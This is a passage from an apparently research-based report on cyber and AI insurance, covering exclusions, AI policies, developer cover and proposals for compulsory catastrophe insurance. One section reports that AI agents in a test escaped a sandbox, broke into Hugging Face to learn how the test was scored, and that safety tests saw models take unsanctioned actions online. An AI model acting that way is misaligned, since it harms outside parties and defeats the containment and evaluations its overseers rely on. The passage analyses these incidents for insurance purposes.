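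A better defence is that insurers influence security by refusing cover. A company that cannot buy a policy without MFA has a reason to adopt MFA even if its premium never falls. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a paper on insurers' new AI exclusions from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that underwriters' requirements determined corporate cybersecurity practice while Congress passed only narrow laws. It concedes that the market matured without any way for underwriters to verify what customers told them. *Strengthening Cyber Resilience Through Insurance* (Pain and Romanosky, 2026) also credits underwriting with better security, but admits that most insurers struggle to assess cyber risk because they see little of their clients' systems. That admission deserves more weight than the praise because the publisher, the Geneva Association,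 is a body of insurance chief executives.

There is better evidence on whether the required controls reduce claims. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* (2024), whose authors work for the cyber insurer Coalition, reviewed 18 studies of real organisations. The most useful is by the broker Marsh, which matched clients' answers to a security questionnaire against claims and incident notices from November 2020 to November 2021. Organisations that hardened their systems, for example by switching off features they did not need, were 5.58 times less likely to have a claim. For the next strongest control, the ratio was 2.92.

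MFA ranked last of the eleven controls that Marsh tested, which is surprising because insurers so often demand it. Microsoft had found that MFA cut the risk of someone breaking into an individual account by 99%. A plausible explanation is that companies say they use MFA but leave some older accounts without it, and an intruder needs only one such account. Marsh's clients may also face more determined attackers than the average Microsoft user. Across the studies, whether a company had a control mattered less than how well it ran the control, which a yes-or-no question doesn't measure.

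Other findings concern measures that a scan can check. Coalition's customers with one unresolved critical flaw were 33% more likely to make a claim, and those running software no longer supported by its maker were 3.69 times more likely. These figures are correlations, and careful companies tend to do many things well. One study found that organisations with MFA paid ransoms less often than those without, 69% against 81%. The organisations with MFA probably also had better backups, since MFA does nothing to restore locked files.

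Some of the controls insurers ask for, especially prompt patching and hardening, are associated with fewer claims. None of these studies compares insured companies with similar uninsured ones, so they cannot show that insurance led companies to adopt the controls.

### Paying claims and paying ransoms

Insurers do provide money after an attack. Pain and Romanosky report that payouts covered close to 70% of incident costs for small and medium-sized policyholders in the United States, Canada and Britain, and that 92% of the potential losses customers reported fell within their cover. But regulators' data show that American insurers closed 28,555 cyber claims without payment in 2024 and only 9,941 with one. These findings can both be true, because customers report incidents that never become losses and some losses fall below the deductible. More than 10,000 of the unpaid claims were also on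 excess policies, which pay only after another policy has run out.

Reimbursing ransoms is the most contentious use of cyber insurance payouts. Suppose a hospital group could restore its systems for $5 million, including lost income, or pay a $1 million ransom. If both costs are insured, the insurer saves $4 million when the group pays the ransom. The ransom also finances the next attack, but the cost of that attack falls mostly on other companies and their insurers. A single insurer that refused to reimburse ransoms would therefore bear the full cost of refusing but receive only a small part of the benefit.

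The industry has built a routine around these payments. One investigator described one firm examining the attack, a second negotiating with the criminals and a third making the payment. Insurers reply that professional negotiators often get victims out of paying. The NAIC cites a security company's figures that negotiators avoid payment in 70% of cases and cut the sums paid by 64%, though the company has an interest in the matter. The NAIC also reports that the average ransom paid by the broker Aon's American clients fell by 77% in 2024, and attributes the fall to better security and negotiation.

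Smaller ransoms should make attacks less profitable, but cyber claims to American insurers rose by almost 40% in the same year. The figures also do not show whether insured victims pay more readily than uninsured ones, so they cannot settle whether insurance contributes to ransomware.

### Reports that nobody writes

After a serious attack, a company hires investigators to find out how the intruder got in. An insurer could learn from their findings which precautions failed. The findings could also help anyone suing the company, so its lawyers try to bring the investigation under attorney-client privilege, which protects legal advice from disclosure in court.

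For *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods interviewed more than sixty lawyers, investigators, insurers and regulators. Lawyers often told investigators not to recommend improvements, and increasingly told them not to write a final report. Insurers almost never received anything in writing and relied on phone calls with the lawyers, which several insurers said were too vague or inaccurate to improve their underwriting. *Lessons Lost* (Woods, Böhme and colleagues, 2023) reports that one of the largest American cyber insurers sees an investigator's report in fewer than 5% of claims. The two papers share three authors and some interviews, so they amount to one body of evidence.

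In 2020 a federal judge made matters worse by refusing to treat an investigator's report on a breach at the bank Capital One as privileged. The rule was meant to give victims of a breach access to the facts, but it led companies to put fewer of them in writing. One lawyer had commissioned written reports in about three-quarters of cases before the decision and said that at most a quarter now had one.

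Insurers helped put lawyers in charge of investigations. The emergency number on a cyber policy often connects to a law firm, which then picks the investigators, and the busiest of these firms worked with 80% of the insurers Woods and colleagues studied. Insurers had a financial reason to accept the secrecy, since they would pay any damages that a frank report helped plaintiffs win. Some also feared losing customers if they demanded reports, and one interviewee said most insurers would not know how to read them.

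The arrangement has considerable advantages as emergency help. A small company with no plan gets experienced people quickly, at prices the insurer has already negotiated, typically about 30% below the market rate. Woods and colleagues conclude that insurance has probably improved planning for attacks. Most of the lawyers they asked thought clients were no less likely to act on spoken advice than on written advice, though lawyers have an interest in believing this and a sizeable minority disagreed.

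By 2022 a few insurers had begun to demand investigators' reports. One had drafted a policy that required customers to hand over every report, and a foreign insurer refused to pay a claim until it saw one. But lawyers' advice has changed little. Mondaq's *Cyber Incident Response*, a law firm's advisory from June 2026, still suggests hiring investigators through a lawyer to help preserve privilege.

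### Verification, shared data and agreed standards

Low premiums explain much of the shallow checking. More than half of American cyber policies in 2024 were add-ons to other insurance, which averaged about $120 each and brought in 4% of the premiums. Ordinary stand-alone policies averaged about $2,500. Neither sum would pay for an expert to examine a company's network. A nuclear site's liability policy costs hundreds of times more than either, and a large policy for a frontier AI developer could cost more still, so cyber insurers' reluctance to inspect small customers is little evidence of what an AI insurer could afford. Premiums that large could pay for expert inspections, but the experts would still need to know what to look for.

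Cyber insurers had trouble with that too, because they lacked data on what goes wrong. American law long required companies to report thefts of personal information but not most other attacks, and many victims kept quiet to protect their reputations. Each insurer could study its own claims but often didn't know which safeguards the victim had in place. In 2022 Congress passed a law requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report attacks to the government, but it had not taken effect when Schwarcz and Wolff wrote in October 2025. They think the government could have started collecting this information twenty years earlier if it had not expected insurers to do so.

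Reporting rules alone would not produce frank investigations. Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods propose keeping investigators' work confidential whether or not a lawyer hired them, but requiring the victim to disclose specified facts about the attack. Woods and colleagues suggest public investigators as another option, like the US board that investigates plane crashes. Both proposals would keep learning from an accident separate from paying for it. Insurers had combined the two, which made learning harder.

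Insurers did not agree on what good security required either. *Does Cyber Insurance Promote Cyber Security Best Practice?* (Adriko and Nurse, 2024) compared insurers' application forms with recognised security standards. The forms covered some areas reasonably well but left out many recommended practices, particularly on management, incident response and recovery. American states have no consistent definition of "reasonable" security that insurers could adopt.

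Britain has a basic government standard, Cyber Essentials, which companies must meet to win certain public contracts. Researchers tested it on four imaginary companies and found that its controls fully or partly protected against 98.5% of the flaws affecting those companies. The test assumed that the companies installed security updates on time. Many real companies do not, and slow patching is among the best predictors of a cyber insurance claim.

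## The market for AI insurance

Most business insurance policies neither mention AI nor exclude it, so a company whose chatbot libels someone may already be covered. Insurers never charged for this "silent" cover, and since 2025 many have prepared to remove it, as they earlier removed cyber losses from general policies. A few have begun selling policies written for AI. These can replace silent cover only to the extent that AI losses are insurable, which insurers judge with a standard checklist.

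### Berliner's nine tests

Baruch Berliner, an actuary at the reinsurer Swiss Re, set out nine tests of insurability in 1982. Five cover whether an insurer can estimate and bear the losses, two cover whether the price and policy limit can suit both insurer and policyholder, and two cover whether society and the law accept the insurance. In October 2025 the Geneva Association (2025) applied all nine to generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images, code or other content. The study's worst rating was a violation of insurability under traditional insurance models. *Gen AI Risks for Businesses*, the Association's summary of the study, singles out maximum possible loss, average loss and information asymmetry as concerns (Jia, Eling and Wang, 2025).

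| Test | What an insurer needs | The problem with generative AI | Violated? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomness | Losses that happen by chance and in a predictable pattern | Few customers check AI output systematically, so nobody can tell whether failures are random | No |
| Maximum possible loss | A worst case the insurer can survive | Faulty code, or a failure in health care or finance, could hurt many customers | Yes |
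| Average loss | A moderate cost per incident | Fines and large-scale misinformation can make incidents expensive | Yes |
| Loss frequency | Enough losses to estimate how often they happen | Little past data, though the Association expects enough in the medium term | No |
| Information asymmetry | Nearly as much knowledge of the risk as the customer has | Insurers struggle to verify how customers manage AI | Yes |
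| Adequate premiums | A price that covers losses and that customers can afford | Uncertainty raises the price, which small firms may not be able to pay | No |
| Acceptable limits | A policy limit high enough to be useful | Insurers hesitate to offer high limits | No |
| Public policy | Cover that society accepts | AI can produce harmful or biased content | No |
| Legal permissibility | Law clear enough to define the risk | Copyright, liability and AI rules are still changing | No |

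The opening summary of the CSIS paper lists loss frequency among the three failed tests, but its fuller discussion names the same three as the Association does. CSIS also counts five tests as strained and one as passed. The passed test is probably loss frequency, since the Association expects that problem to ease.

The maximum possible loss from generative AI is too large for insurers because one defect in a popular model could harm thousands of customers at once. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times that insurers cannot afford a mistake by an AI provider that causes 1,000 or 10,000 losses. CSIS thinks AI is worse than cyber risk in this respect because a breach at one company does not automatically spread to others with the same software. The NotPetya malware did spread that way, so the difference is one of degree.

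CSIS's claim that premiums are guesses because AI losses have no stable average is easier to dispute. Its examples range from the C$812 Air Canada owed after its chatbot misled a customer, through a $25 million deepfake fraud against the engineering firm Arup, to Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. These are different kinds of loss, and no insurer would need to cover them all in one policy. An insurer that covered only chatbots' mistakes in customer service would face a much narrower range of losses.

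CSIS considers information asymmetry the most basic failure in this market, because the others become easier to fix once insurers can see what their customers do. The organisers of a 2025 survey of 144 people in the Lloyd's market noted that most answers rested on opinion rather than data, partly because insurers ask customers little about their use of AI. Developers' secrecy adds to the problem. Anthropic lets only vetted organisations use its strongest hacking model, and the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re complained in June 2026 that this left underwriters unable to judge what such models can do.

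The Association also surveyed 600 people who buy insurance for companies in six countries. Over 90% wanted cover for generative AI, and more than two-thirds said they would pay at least 10% more in premiums for it. Carrier Management (2025), a trade magazine, reports that fewer than 40% of firms with under 20 staff would pay that much. Demand was strongest among heavy users of AI and companies that had already suffered a serious failure, which the Association sees as a warning of adverse selection. An insurer can ask about heavy use and charge for it, so heavy use alone does not cause adverse selection, which arises from what the insurer cannot find out, such as whether anyone at the company checks the AI's output.

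The Association calls its own ratings subjective. They also concern businesses that use AI, not the companies that build frontier models. For those companies, the worst-case loss is larger and insurers have fewer customers to spread it over.

### The exclusions

The Insurance Services Office (ISO), a subsidiary of the data company Verisk, writes standard wording that many American insurers use. In January 2026, three of its exclusions became available for insurers to add, if they choose, to commercial general liability policies, which cover injuries to outsiders, damage to their property and wrongs such as libel. As National Law Review describes them, the exclusions apply to losses arising from generative AI. Form CG 40 47 excludes all of these types of loss, CG 40 48 excludes only libel and similar claims, and CG 35 08 excludes injuries and property damage from a company's products or finished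 work.

Verisk's general liability exclusions define generative AI as any trained system that can create content or responses, according to *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, a notice from the Big I, the trade association of independent insurance agents. The definition does not distinguish between a model the insured company built and a chatbot its staff use in a browser.

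Some published figures on these exclusions count state-level records, and others count insurers. Rosanes, in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, reports a tally by Trades Coverage, which sells insurance, of 4,078 state-level records up to July 31, 2026, of which 2,369 were already in force. An insurer that files in 40 states creates 40 records, so the number of insurers is far smaller, and CSIS puts it at more than 60 in 2026. Big I's *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026* lists Liberty Mutual, Travelers and Berkshire Hathaway among the leading filers early in the year.

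State regulators approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI risks, The Information found in April 2026. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* adds that Florida, Connecticut and Maryland approved the most. Insurers do not have to use the approved wording. AIG, for example, obtained the option but said it had no plans to use it. These figures do not measure the share of American businesses that have lost cover.

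CSIS illustrates insurers' retreat from AI with a chart of 14 AI risks against eight kinds of insurance, in which 90 of the 112 combinations are excluded. But the Geneva Association adapted the chart from a 2023 Aon analysis, done more than two years before the standard exclusions took effect. Many of the gaps are also not specific to AI. For example, a general liability policy does not cover patent infringement, whether or not AI was involved.

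The wording of an exclusion can matter more than how many insurers use it. The insurer W.R. Berkley proposed to exclude any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, including products that incorporate it. American liability insurers usually decide whether to pay for a customer's legal defence based on the allegations in the complaint, before any have been proved. Under Berkley's wording, an insurer could refuse to pay for a company's defence because the complaint alleged AI use, even if the company had never used AI.

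Suppose a building firm asks a chatbot to draft a site safety plan, and a visitor later falls from a scaffold. The visitor's complaint blames a loose plank and, in one sentence, the plan. If the firm's liability policy contains Berkley's wording, the firm might have to pay for the whole case itself. The visitor might then go uncompensated if the firm could not pay, so a shrewd lawyer would leave the chatbot out of the complaint. Broad exclusions therefore give both sides a reason not to mention AI's part in an accident, and insurers would learn less about how often AI causes harm.

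The scope of an AI exclusion also depends on the words that link the AI to the claim. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* explains that some exclusions remove claims "for" a particular loss, while others remove claims "arising out of" AI output, which can include a loss with only an incidental link to AI. Policyholder Pulse, a blog for insurance buyers, quotes broader wording from Hamilton Insurance Group that excludes claims "in any way involving" generative AI. *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies* (Dubose and Van Houten, 2026) quotes similar wording that applies only to AI used "by the insured", which would leave a company covered when somebody else's AI harms it.

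Dubose and Van Houten are policyholders' lawyers, so they have an interest in alarming clients about exclusions. Courts have not yet ruled on how broadly this language applies. American judges often read unclear exclusions against the insurer that wrote them, as New Jersey courts did in Merck's case, but "any actual or alleged use" is broad rather than unclear.

### What companies can buy

The Chinese state insurer PICC and a few Western firms now sell insurance that explicitly covers AI risks. The four best-known Western products pay out under different conditions.

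| Seller | What triggers payment | What the seller looks at | Policy limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Munich Re (aiSure) | The model performs worse than an agreed level | The model's error rate and how the customer tests it | Set in each contract |
| Armilla | The model's errors or poor performance lead to legal costs, damages or regulatory liability | The quality of the model | Up to $25 million |
| Testudo | Someone makes a legal claim over the customer's generative AI during the policy period | Patterns in AI lawsuits, which Testudo compiles | Within the $25–50 million ceiling that CSIS gives for such products |
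| AIUC | An AI agent fails and causes a loss | An AIUC-1 audit and hostile testing | Up to $50 million |

Munich Re has sold aiSure, which insures the performance of AI models, since 2018. The insurer and the customer agree on a target accuracy or error rate for one defined use, and the policy pays when the model misses the target. Suppose a bank uses a model to screen 100,000 mortgage applications a year, with an agreed error rate of 2% and a fixed payment of $500 for each error above that. If the measured rate is 3%, the model has made 1,000 extra errors, and the insurer pays $500,000. Payment doesn't require a lawsuit or agreement on why the model failed.

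This design avoids several of the problems Berliner identified. An underwriter can run the model on thousands of past applications and count its errors to estimate how often losses occur and their average size. The price then depends on how well the model works, which is rare in cyber insurance, where insurers mostly charge by revenue. But developers already have a commercial reason to fix errors that customers notice, so the cover adds least to safety where it is easiest to sell.

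Armilla is a managing general agent, a firm that designs and sells policies while other insurers carry the losses. Chaucer and Axis Capital, which run syndicates at Lloyd's, back its current policy. Armilla began in late 2023 with warranties on model quality, much like Munich Re's product. Its newer policy also covers legal claims that Armilla can't count as it can model errors, including breaches of regulations and lawsuits over false information a chatbot makes up.

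In January 2026, Testudo launched a claims-made policy for medium and large companies that use generative AI. It covers claims that arrive while the policy is in force, regardless of when the AI made the mistake. Insurers like this form for new risks because they don't have to wait for claims over old mistakes after the policy ends. Testudo's database shows which kinds of companies get sued, but little about whether one customer controls its AI better than another.

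AIUC, the firm that employs Trout, insures companies against failures of AI agents, systems that take actions such as issuing refunds or changing files. Its certification standard, AIUC-1, covers data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and effects on society. An outside auditor examines a company's controls, and testers attack the agent with prompts designed to make it misbehave. The certificate lasts a year, and the testers repeat their attacks every quarter. AIUC's policyholders include ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices.

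Testing an agent's behaviour is a clear improvement on the yes-or-no questionnaire that cyber insurers relied on. However, the agent's underlying model may change between quarterly tests, and a test can only include attacks that somebody has thought of. AIUC also writes the standard that its own customers must meet. It has an incentive to sell more certificates, which conflicts with its incentive to avoid claims. The second incentive is weaker if AIUC passes more of each loss to other insurers.

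Some insurers add AI cover to existing policies instead. AXA XL offers an extension to its cyber policy that covers poisoned training data, using material without the right to do so, and breaches of the EU's AI Act. It helps companies that run their own generative AI, but may not help those that use a service such as ChatGPT, because neither they nor their insurer can inspect the model or its training data. In June 2026 the insurer CFC added explicit AI cover to seven of its product lines.

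The new policies also have limits that buyers need to check. Bloomberg Law notes that some cover only models the customer has declared, and only for their declared purpose, while others exclude "black-box" systems that the customer cannot explain. Since nobody can fully explain how a large language model reaches an answer, an insurer could cite that exclusion against almost any claim involving one.

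The consultancy Deloitte predicts that AI insurance will bring in $4.7 billion of premiums worldwide by 2032, less than a third of what cyber insurance collected in 2025.

### The developers' own cover

The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had obtained up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks by October 2025, with Aon as its broker. By comparison, American Nuclear Insurers sells $500 million of cover for a single nuclear site, and Trout thinks private insurers could supply $20 billion to one company. Kalinich said the insurance industry did not yet have enough capacity for companies that provide AI models.

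A policy of that size would hardly change a developer's behaviour. In the earlier example, a firm with a 0.1% yearly chance of causing $1 trillion of harm would pay about $300,000 a year for $300 million of cover. The safety measure that halves this risk costs $40 million but would cut the premium by only $150,000 a year.

The $300 million also looks small beside the lawsuits OpenAI faces over copyright and over the death of a teenager who had long conversations with ChatGPT. That gap is a poor measure of how much insurers would cover for a future accident, because they rarely sell cover for a dispute already under way. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds to cover multi-billion dollar AI lawsuits*, insurers also fear "nuclear verdicts", enormous jury awards against young technology companies.

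OpenAI has considered insuring itself with money from its investors. One way is to set up a captive, an insurance company that insures only its owner. A captive can give the owner access to reinsurers, and it makes the owner set money aside. Unless a reinsurer takes on some of the risk, though, a captive adds no outside money for victims and gives no outsider a reason to inspect the owner.

Developers also use contracts to limit their liability. OpenAI's standard business terms cap its liability to a customer at what that customer paid in the previous twelve months. A clinic that paid $50,000 for a year's service and then lost a $5 million lawsuit over the model's advice could recover at most 1% of its loss from OpenAI. Developers make an exception for copyright claims against their customers, which they promise to cover. Customers bear most other losses, which their own insurers may now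 exclude.

Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports that Anthropic's insurance covered only part of its $1.5 billion copyright settlement and the company paid the rest itself. The IPO filing also disclosed rising costs for directors' and officers' insurance, and uncapped promises to compensate others.

Anthropic's share prospectus, published in October 2026, has 93 pages on risks, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. In it, Anthropic warned that any single insurer, and potentially "the insurance industry in the aggregate", might lack the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Anthropic also warned that it might be unable to buy insurance for some AI liabilities on reasonable terms, or at all, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*.

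The passage is consistent with Trout's estimate of insurers' combined surplus, but it is not an actuarial estimate. Companies write prospectus warnings partly to protect themselves from investors who might later complain that they weren't warned. The offering, which the Associated Press put at about $81 billion, probably left Anthropic better able to pay claims than it was when Trout compared developers' finances in 2025.

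### The Hugging Face break-in

On July 16, 2026 Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, disclosed that an intruder had stolen credentials and moved through its internal systems for about four days. Five days later OpenAI acknowledged that the intruder was its own AI. OpenAI had been testing its models' hacking ability with their safety guardrails switched off, in an environment that should have been sealed. The models found an unknown flaw in the software separating them from the internet, got out and broke into Hugging Face, but took no customer data. According to CSIS, they were looking for the test's answers. METR, an independent evaluator that investigated in August, concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

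The harm was modest compared with large breaches, and the victim had done nothing unusual, so the case is a fair test of ordinary insurance. Policies are private contracts, so the answers here are based on common policy wordings and the facts of the case.

To claim on its own cyber policy, Hugging Face would first have to show unauthorised access to its systems. Most cyber policies cover such access whoever the intruder is, and would pay for investigators, lawyers, repairs and any income lost after a waiting period, less the deductible. If a policy required an attack by a "person", the insurer could argue that AI agents don't qualify, but the argument would be weak because OpenAI ran the agents and a company is a legal person.

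The exclusion for state-backed attacks would not apply, since no government was involved. An AI exclusion might apply, depending on its wording. If it applied only to AI used "by the insured", Hugging Face would still be covered, because the AI was OpenAI's. If it applied to "any actual or alleged use" of AI by anyone, the insurer could refuse the claim.

Hugging Face also asked OpenAI for a full log of the agents' actions and $100 million of computing power for community defences, which OpenAI had not agreed to provide. Hugging Face's own insurance policy would not pay for those defences, because they are not a loss it suffered. Once the insurer had paid the covered costs, it could usually sue OpenAI in Hugging Face's place to recover them. The two companies had no contract, so OpenAI's twelve-month liability cap would not protect it.

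OpenAI's general liability policy would probably pay nothing, even without an AI exclusion such as CG 40 47, because nobody was hurt and standard policies no longer treat data as tangible property.

**OpenAI's technology and cyber policies.** Technology companies buy errors and omissions cover, which pays when their services fail a customer. Hugging Face was not a customer, and the test was internal, so the insurer could argue that OpenAI was not providing a service. The liability part of a cyber policy is more likely to apply, because it often covers harm to outsiders when a security failure lets an attack spread from the policyholder's network to theirs. After the break-in, a guide written with input from about 700 chief information security officers advised companies to check how their policies define a "user". If the word means an employee or contractor, the policy may not cover what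 a rogue agent does.

Liability policies commonly exclude harm that the policyholder expected or intended. An insurer could point out that OpenAI had switched off the guardrails and told the models to hack. OpenAI could answer that it had built a sealed environment to keep the attacks inside. Insurers would also have to decide whether 700 agents carried out one attack or many, since each event may carry its own deductible. Most policies treat related acts as one event. If OpenAI gave Hugging Face the computing power without its insurer's consent, OpenAI would probably have to bear the cost.

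An AI performance policy like Munich Re's would not pay, because the agents did not fall short on an agreed task. A policy limited to declared models used for declared purposes would not cover an unreleased model in a hacking test. Testudo's policy requires a legal claim and is for companies that use AI, not those that build it. OpenAI's own $300 million of cover may be the only AI policy with a chance of paying, but its wording is not public.

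California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. Foreseeability is a matter of negligence, which California allows insurers to cover, unlike wilful acts. But section 533.5 of the state's Insurance Code forbids insurers to pay penalties or restitution when the attorney general sues under the unfair competition law, and relieves them of paying for the defence. If the suit relies on that law, OpenAI's insurers may owe nothing for those claims, whatever their policies say.

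CSIS presents ISO's work on new exclusions for AI agents as the market's reaction to such incidents. But ISO confirmed that work on July 10, before the break-in became public, so insurers were already worried. In August the UK AI Security Institute gave them more reason to worry when it reported that OpenAI and Anthropic models had taken unsanctioned action on the live internet in 10 of 122 safety-test runs. AIUC, with researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic, estimated in July that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents lies in silent cover that nobody has priced. AIUC sells the alternative, but the Hugging Face case supports its point that whether old policies cover such losses is left to chance.

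### Whether fears of uninsurability are exaggerated

Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, American professors of insurance and tort law, think that fears of AI being uninsurable are exaggerated. The market for ordinary business losses gives their view some support. The Geneva Association notes that cyber insurance also began with narrow policies and very low limits in the late 1990s. It then grew into a large market. Most of the obstacles in the Hugging Face case also come from definitions that insurers could rewrite at the next renewal if enough customers paid for it.

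CSIS is more pessimistic, arguing that many businesses effectively cannot undertake an activity without insurance, and that AI companies cannot wait the twenty years that cyber insurance took to mature. The first claim is doubtful for large companies. OpenAI and Anthropic have grown quickly with little insurance against their biggest risks, and 71% of the businesses in the Geneva Association's survey already use generative AI. The claim is more plausible for a small contractor whose clients require proof of insurance.

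A risk can also be insurable even if it fails one of Berliner's tests. Nuclear accidents fail the test for maximum possible loss, but insurers have covered the first part of that loss since 1957. They could do the same for frontier AI developers, and to a small extent they already do. For a catastrophe, though, how much a policy covers matters more than whether one exists. OpenAI's $300 million in coverage would pay for 0.03% of a trillion-dollar loss.

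## Proposals for compulsory AI cover and a public backstop

Frontier AI developers buy little insurance against catastrophe because most of the benefit would go to other people, and insurers offer little because they cannot estimate the losses. Several researchers want laws that require developers to carry insurance and that settle in advance who pays for losses too large for insurers to cover. As of early December 2026, no jurisdiction appears to require frontier developers to carry catastrophe cover.

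Trout, who works for the insurance seller AIUC, makes the most detailed case for compulsory cover. AIUC would probably gain from a larger market, although the law he prefers would give the business to a new institution owned by the developers or run jointly by insurers.

### When insurers reduce harm

For insurance to make an industry safer than lawsuits alone would, insurers' efforts to reduce risk must outweigh the moral hazard that insurance creates. Trout argues that the outcome depends on the type of customer, risk and insurer, and on the structure of the market.

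Insurers give large customers more attention because these customers can supply detailed information and their premiums pay for expert advice. People in the industry told Trout that insurers spend a disproportionate share of their effort on policies with limits above roughly $100 million. Households and small firms mostly get a standard contract.

Insurers also work harder on risks that could ruin them. Studies of environmental insurance found that cover for frequent, minor pollution had a weak effect on safety or made it worse, while cover for disasters such as oil spills appears to have reduced them. But the insurer has to know the danger exists. Life insurers had planned for epidemics and came through COVID-19 fairly well, but insurers that covered businesses for lost income had not foreseen long lockdowns and took heavy losses. Trout concludes that insurers can price a danger they have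 recognised but cannot measure, but fail on dangers nobody has thought of.

Liability insurers can cut their payouts either by preventing harm or by helping customers avoid blame for it. Cyber insurers did some of the latter when they let lawyers stop investigators from writing down their findings. Trout favours strict liability partly because it reduces the benefit of hiding carelessness.

The insurers with the best safety records are mostly customer-owned mutuals and specialists such as American Nuclear Insurers. National compensation funds are at the other extreme. The American oil spill fund's main income, for example, is a fixed tax on each barrel, so careless companies pay the same rate as careful ones.

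Competition between insurers can weaken their efforts to prevent losses. If one insurer pays to make a customer safer, a rival can offer that customer a lower price and take the benefit. A monopoly insurer keeps the benefit, and Trout cites studies in which monopolies spent more on preventing losses. Under a negligence rule, though, a monopoly may prefer low standards, because courts often judge a company's care against the custom of its industry, and an insurer that covers the whole industry would pay more claims if that custom improved.

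### Trout's two mandates

Frontier AI's few, very large potential customers and its risk of rare, enormous losses fit Trout's conditions, but its novelty does not. Trout compares two laws to show how much depends on the details.

| | Broad and shallow | Narrow and deep |
|---|---|---|
| Who must insure | Many developers and businesses that use their models | The few developers at the frontier |
| Harms covered | A wide range, including small and frequent ones | Named catastrophes only |
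| Minimum cover | About $100 million | About $2 billion or more |
| Exclusions | Insurers may add many | None for failures of critical infrastructure or for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear harm |
| Who may insure | Almost any insurer, including a captive | Only insurers with strong financial ratings, and no captives |

Trout expects the broad law to achieve little beyond giving businesses clearer policies. Insurers would compete for a new market, wait to learn the right price from claims, and exclude catastrophes if the law allowed it. The largest developers would insure themselves through captives, which have no reason to be stricter than their owners.

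Under the narrow law, an insurer with $2 billion at stake on each of a handful of customers would have to study the danger in advance rather than wait for claims. The obstacle is supply. Insurers told Trout that they might sell cover of up to a few hundred million dollars at 6% to 10% of the limit per year, compared with 0.05% to 0.5% for a typical cyber policy. He expects the market to fail much beyond $500 million. His $20 billion figure estimates the most that private insurers could supply to one company, which is far more than they would choose to supply for this risk.

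He would therefore have the government encourage developers to form a mutual, and threaten them with a joint underwriting association if they did not. Through such an association, the state makes insurers share a risk that none of them wants to take alone. It would charge developers more than a mutual, because a mutual returns its surplus to its members. The mutual could also borrow engineers from the developers, who have most of the expertise. Either body would almost certainly be the only seller of the cover.

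Trout bars captives because they do what their owners want. A mutual with about five members would be close to its customers, so it could have the same weakness in a milder form. He relies on the required financial rating to keep the mutual from charging too little.

The high price of cover might matter more than the amount. The earlier hypothetical firm has a 0.1% chance each year of causing $1 trillion of harm and could halve that chance for $40 million a year. A premium equal to the expected payout on $2 billion of cover would be $2 million, so the measure would save the firm $1 million on its premium. If insurers instead charged 8% of the limit, the premium would be $160 million. An insurer that halved its price for the measure would then save the firm $80 million, and the firm would adopt it. The incentive in this case comes almost entirely from the insurer's uncertainty, and it disappears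 if the insurer charges $160 million whatever the firm does.

### Insurers in place of chosen auditors

An insurer can reward precautions only if it can find out about them. One proposed remedy is for the state to license independent verification organisations, private bodies that would check developers against safety goals set by the government. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield developed the idea as "regulatory markets", and the policy writer Dean Ball has argued for his own version, which the nonprofit Fathom has turned into model legislation.

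Weil (2026) reports in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* that lawmakers have begun to consider using verifiers to check AI developers. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, would make the largest developers hire licensed verifiers, who would report to federal overseers. Connecticut has enacted a pilot with up to five verifiers, whose certificates would help a company in court without protecting it completely. California's SB 813, which Fathom backed, would have shielded certified developers from lawsuits over harm, but it failed.

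CSIS also recommends licensed verifiers, and standards for them to audit against, so that insurers know more about their customers. Anthropic and OpenAI support outside checks too. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a draft federal bill under which evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would have 72 hours to report an imminent danger. OpenAI has backed California bills on independent safety assessments and standards for auditors, according to the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI backs slew of California AI bills while calling for national regulation*.

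Weil objects that in the leading proposals the developer would choose and pay the organisation that certifies it. Before the 2008 financial crisis, companies that issued securities could likewise choose the credit-rating agency most likely to approve them, and the agencies competed by being lenient. The state could revoke the licences of verifiers that are too lenient, but it would need the technical expertise to check their judgements, and the reason for using private verifiers was that the state lacked that expertise.

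Weil would require developers to carry liability insurance and let the insurer assess the risk. The insurer could hire the same specialists, or even the same verification firm, but it would lose money if the assessment was wrong. Weil points out that fire insurers backed the testing laboratory that became Underwriters Laboratories in 1894, because they paid when electrical equipment burned buildings down. Manufacturers now pay for its tests, and he thinks this works because buyers are usually the people at risk from the products. But frontier AI puts many people at risk who never bought it. He sees a closer parallel in car insurers, who fund a crash-testing institute that also rates how well cars avoid hitting pedestrians.

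The argument is persuasive about verifiers but less so about insurers. A developer would choose and pay its insurer too, and could shop for a lenient one. Cyber insurers had money at stake and still settled for questionnaires, then cut prices while their losses grew. The financial incentive to be careful is weakest for rare disasters. If an accident happens once in a thousand years on average, an insurer that charges half the right price will make a profit almost every year and look more efficient than its careful rivals.

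Weil accepts part of this. He writes that for the most extreme risks, an insurer has no more at stake than a paid auditor, because the loss would bankrupt it. He would make insurers disclose their risk assessments, hold them liable for false ones, and keep public oversight of the dangers that premiums do not reflect. The government would still need some of the expertise that his scheme is meant to make unnecessary, though for fewer risks.

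### The liability that developers would insure

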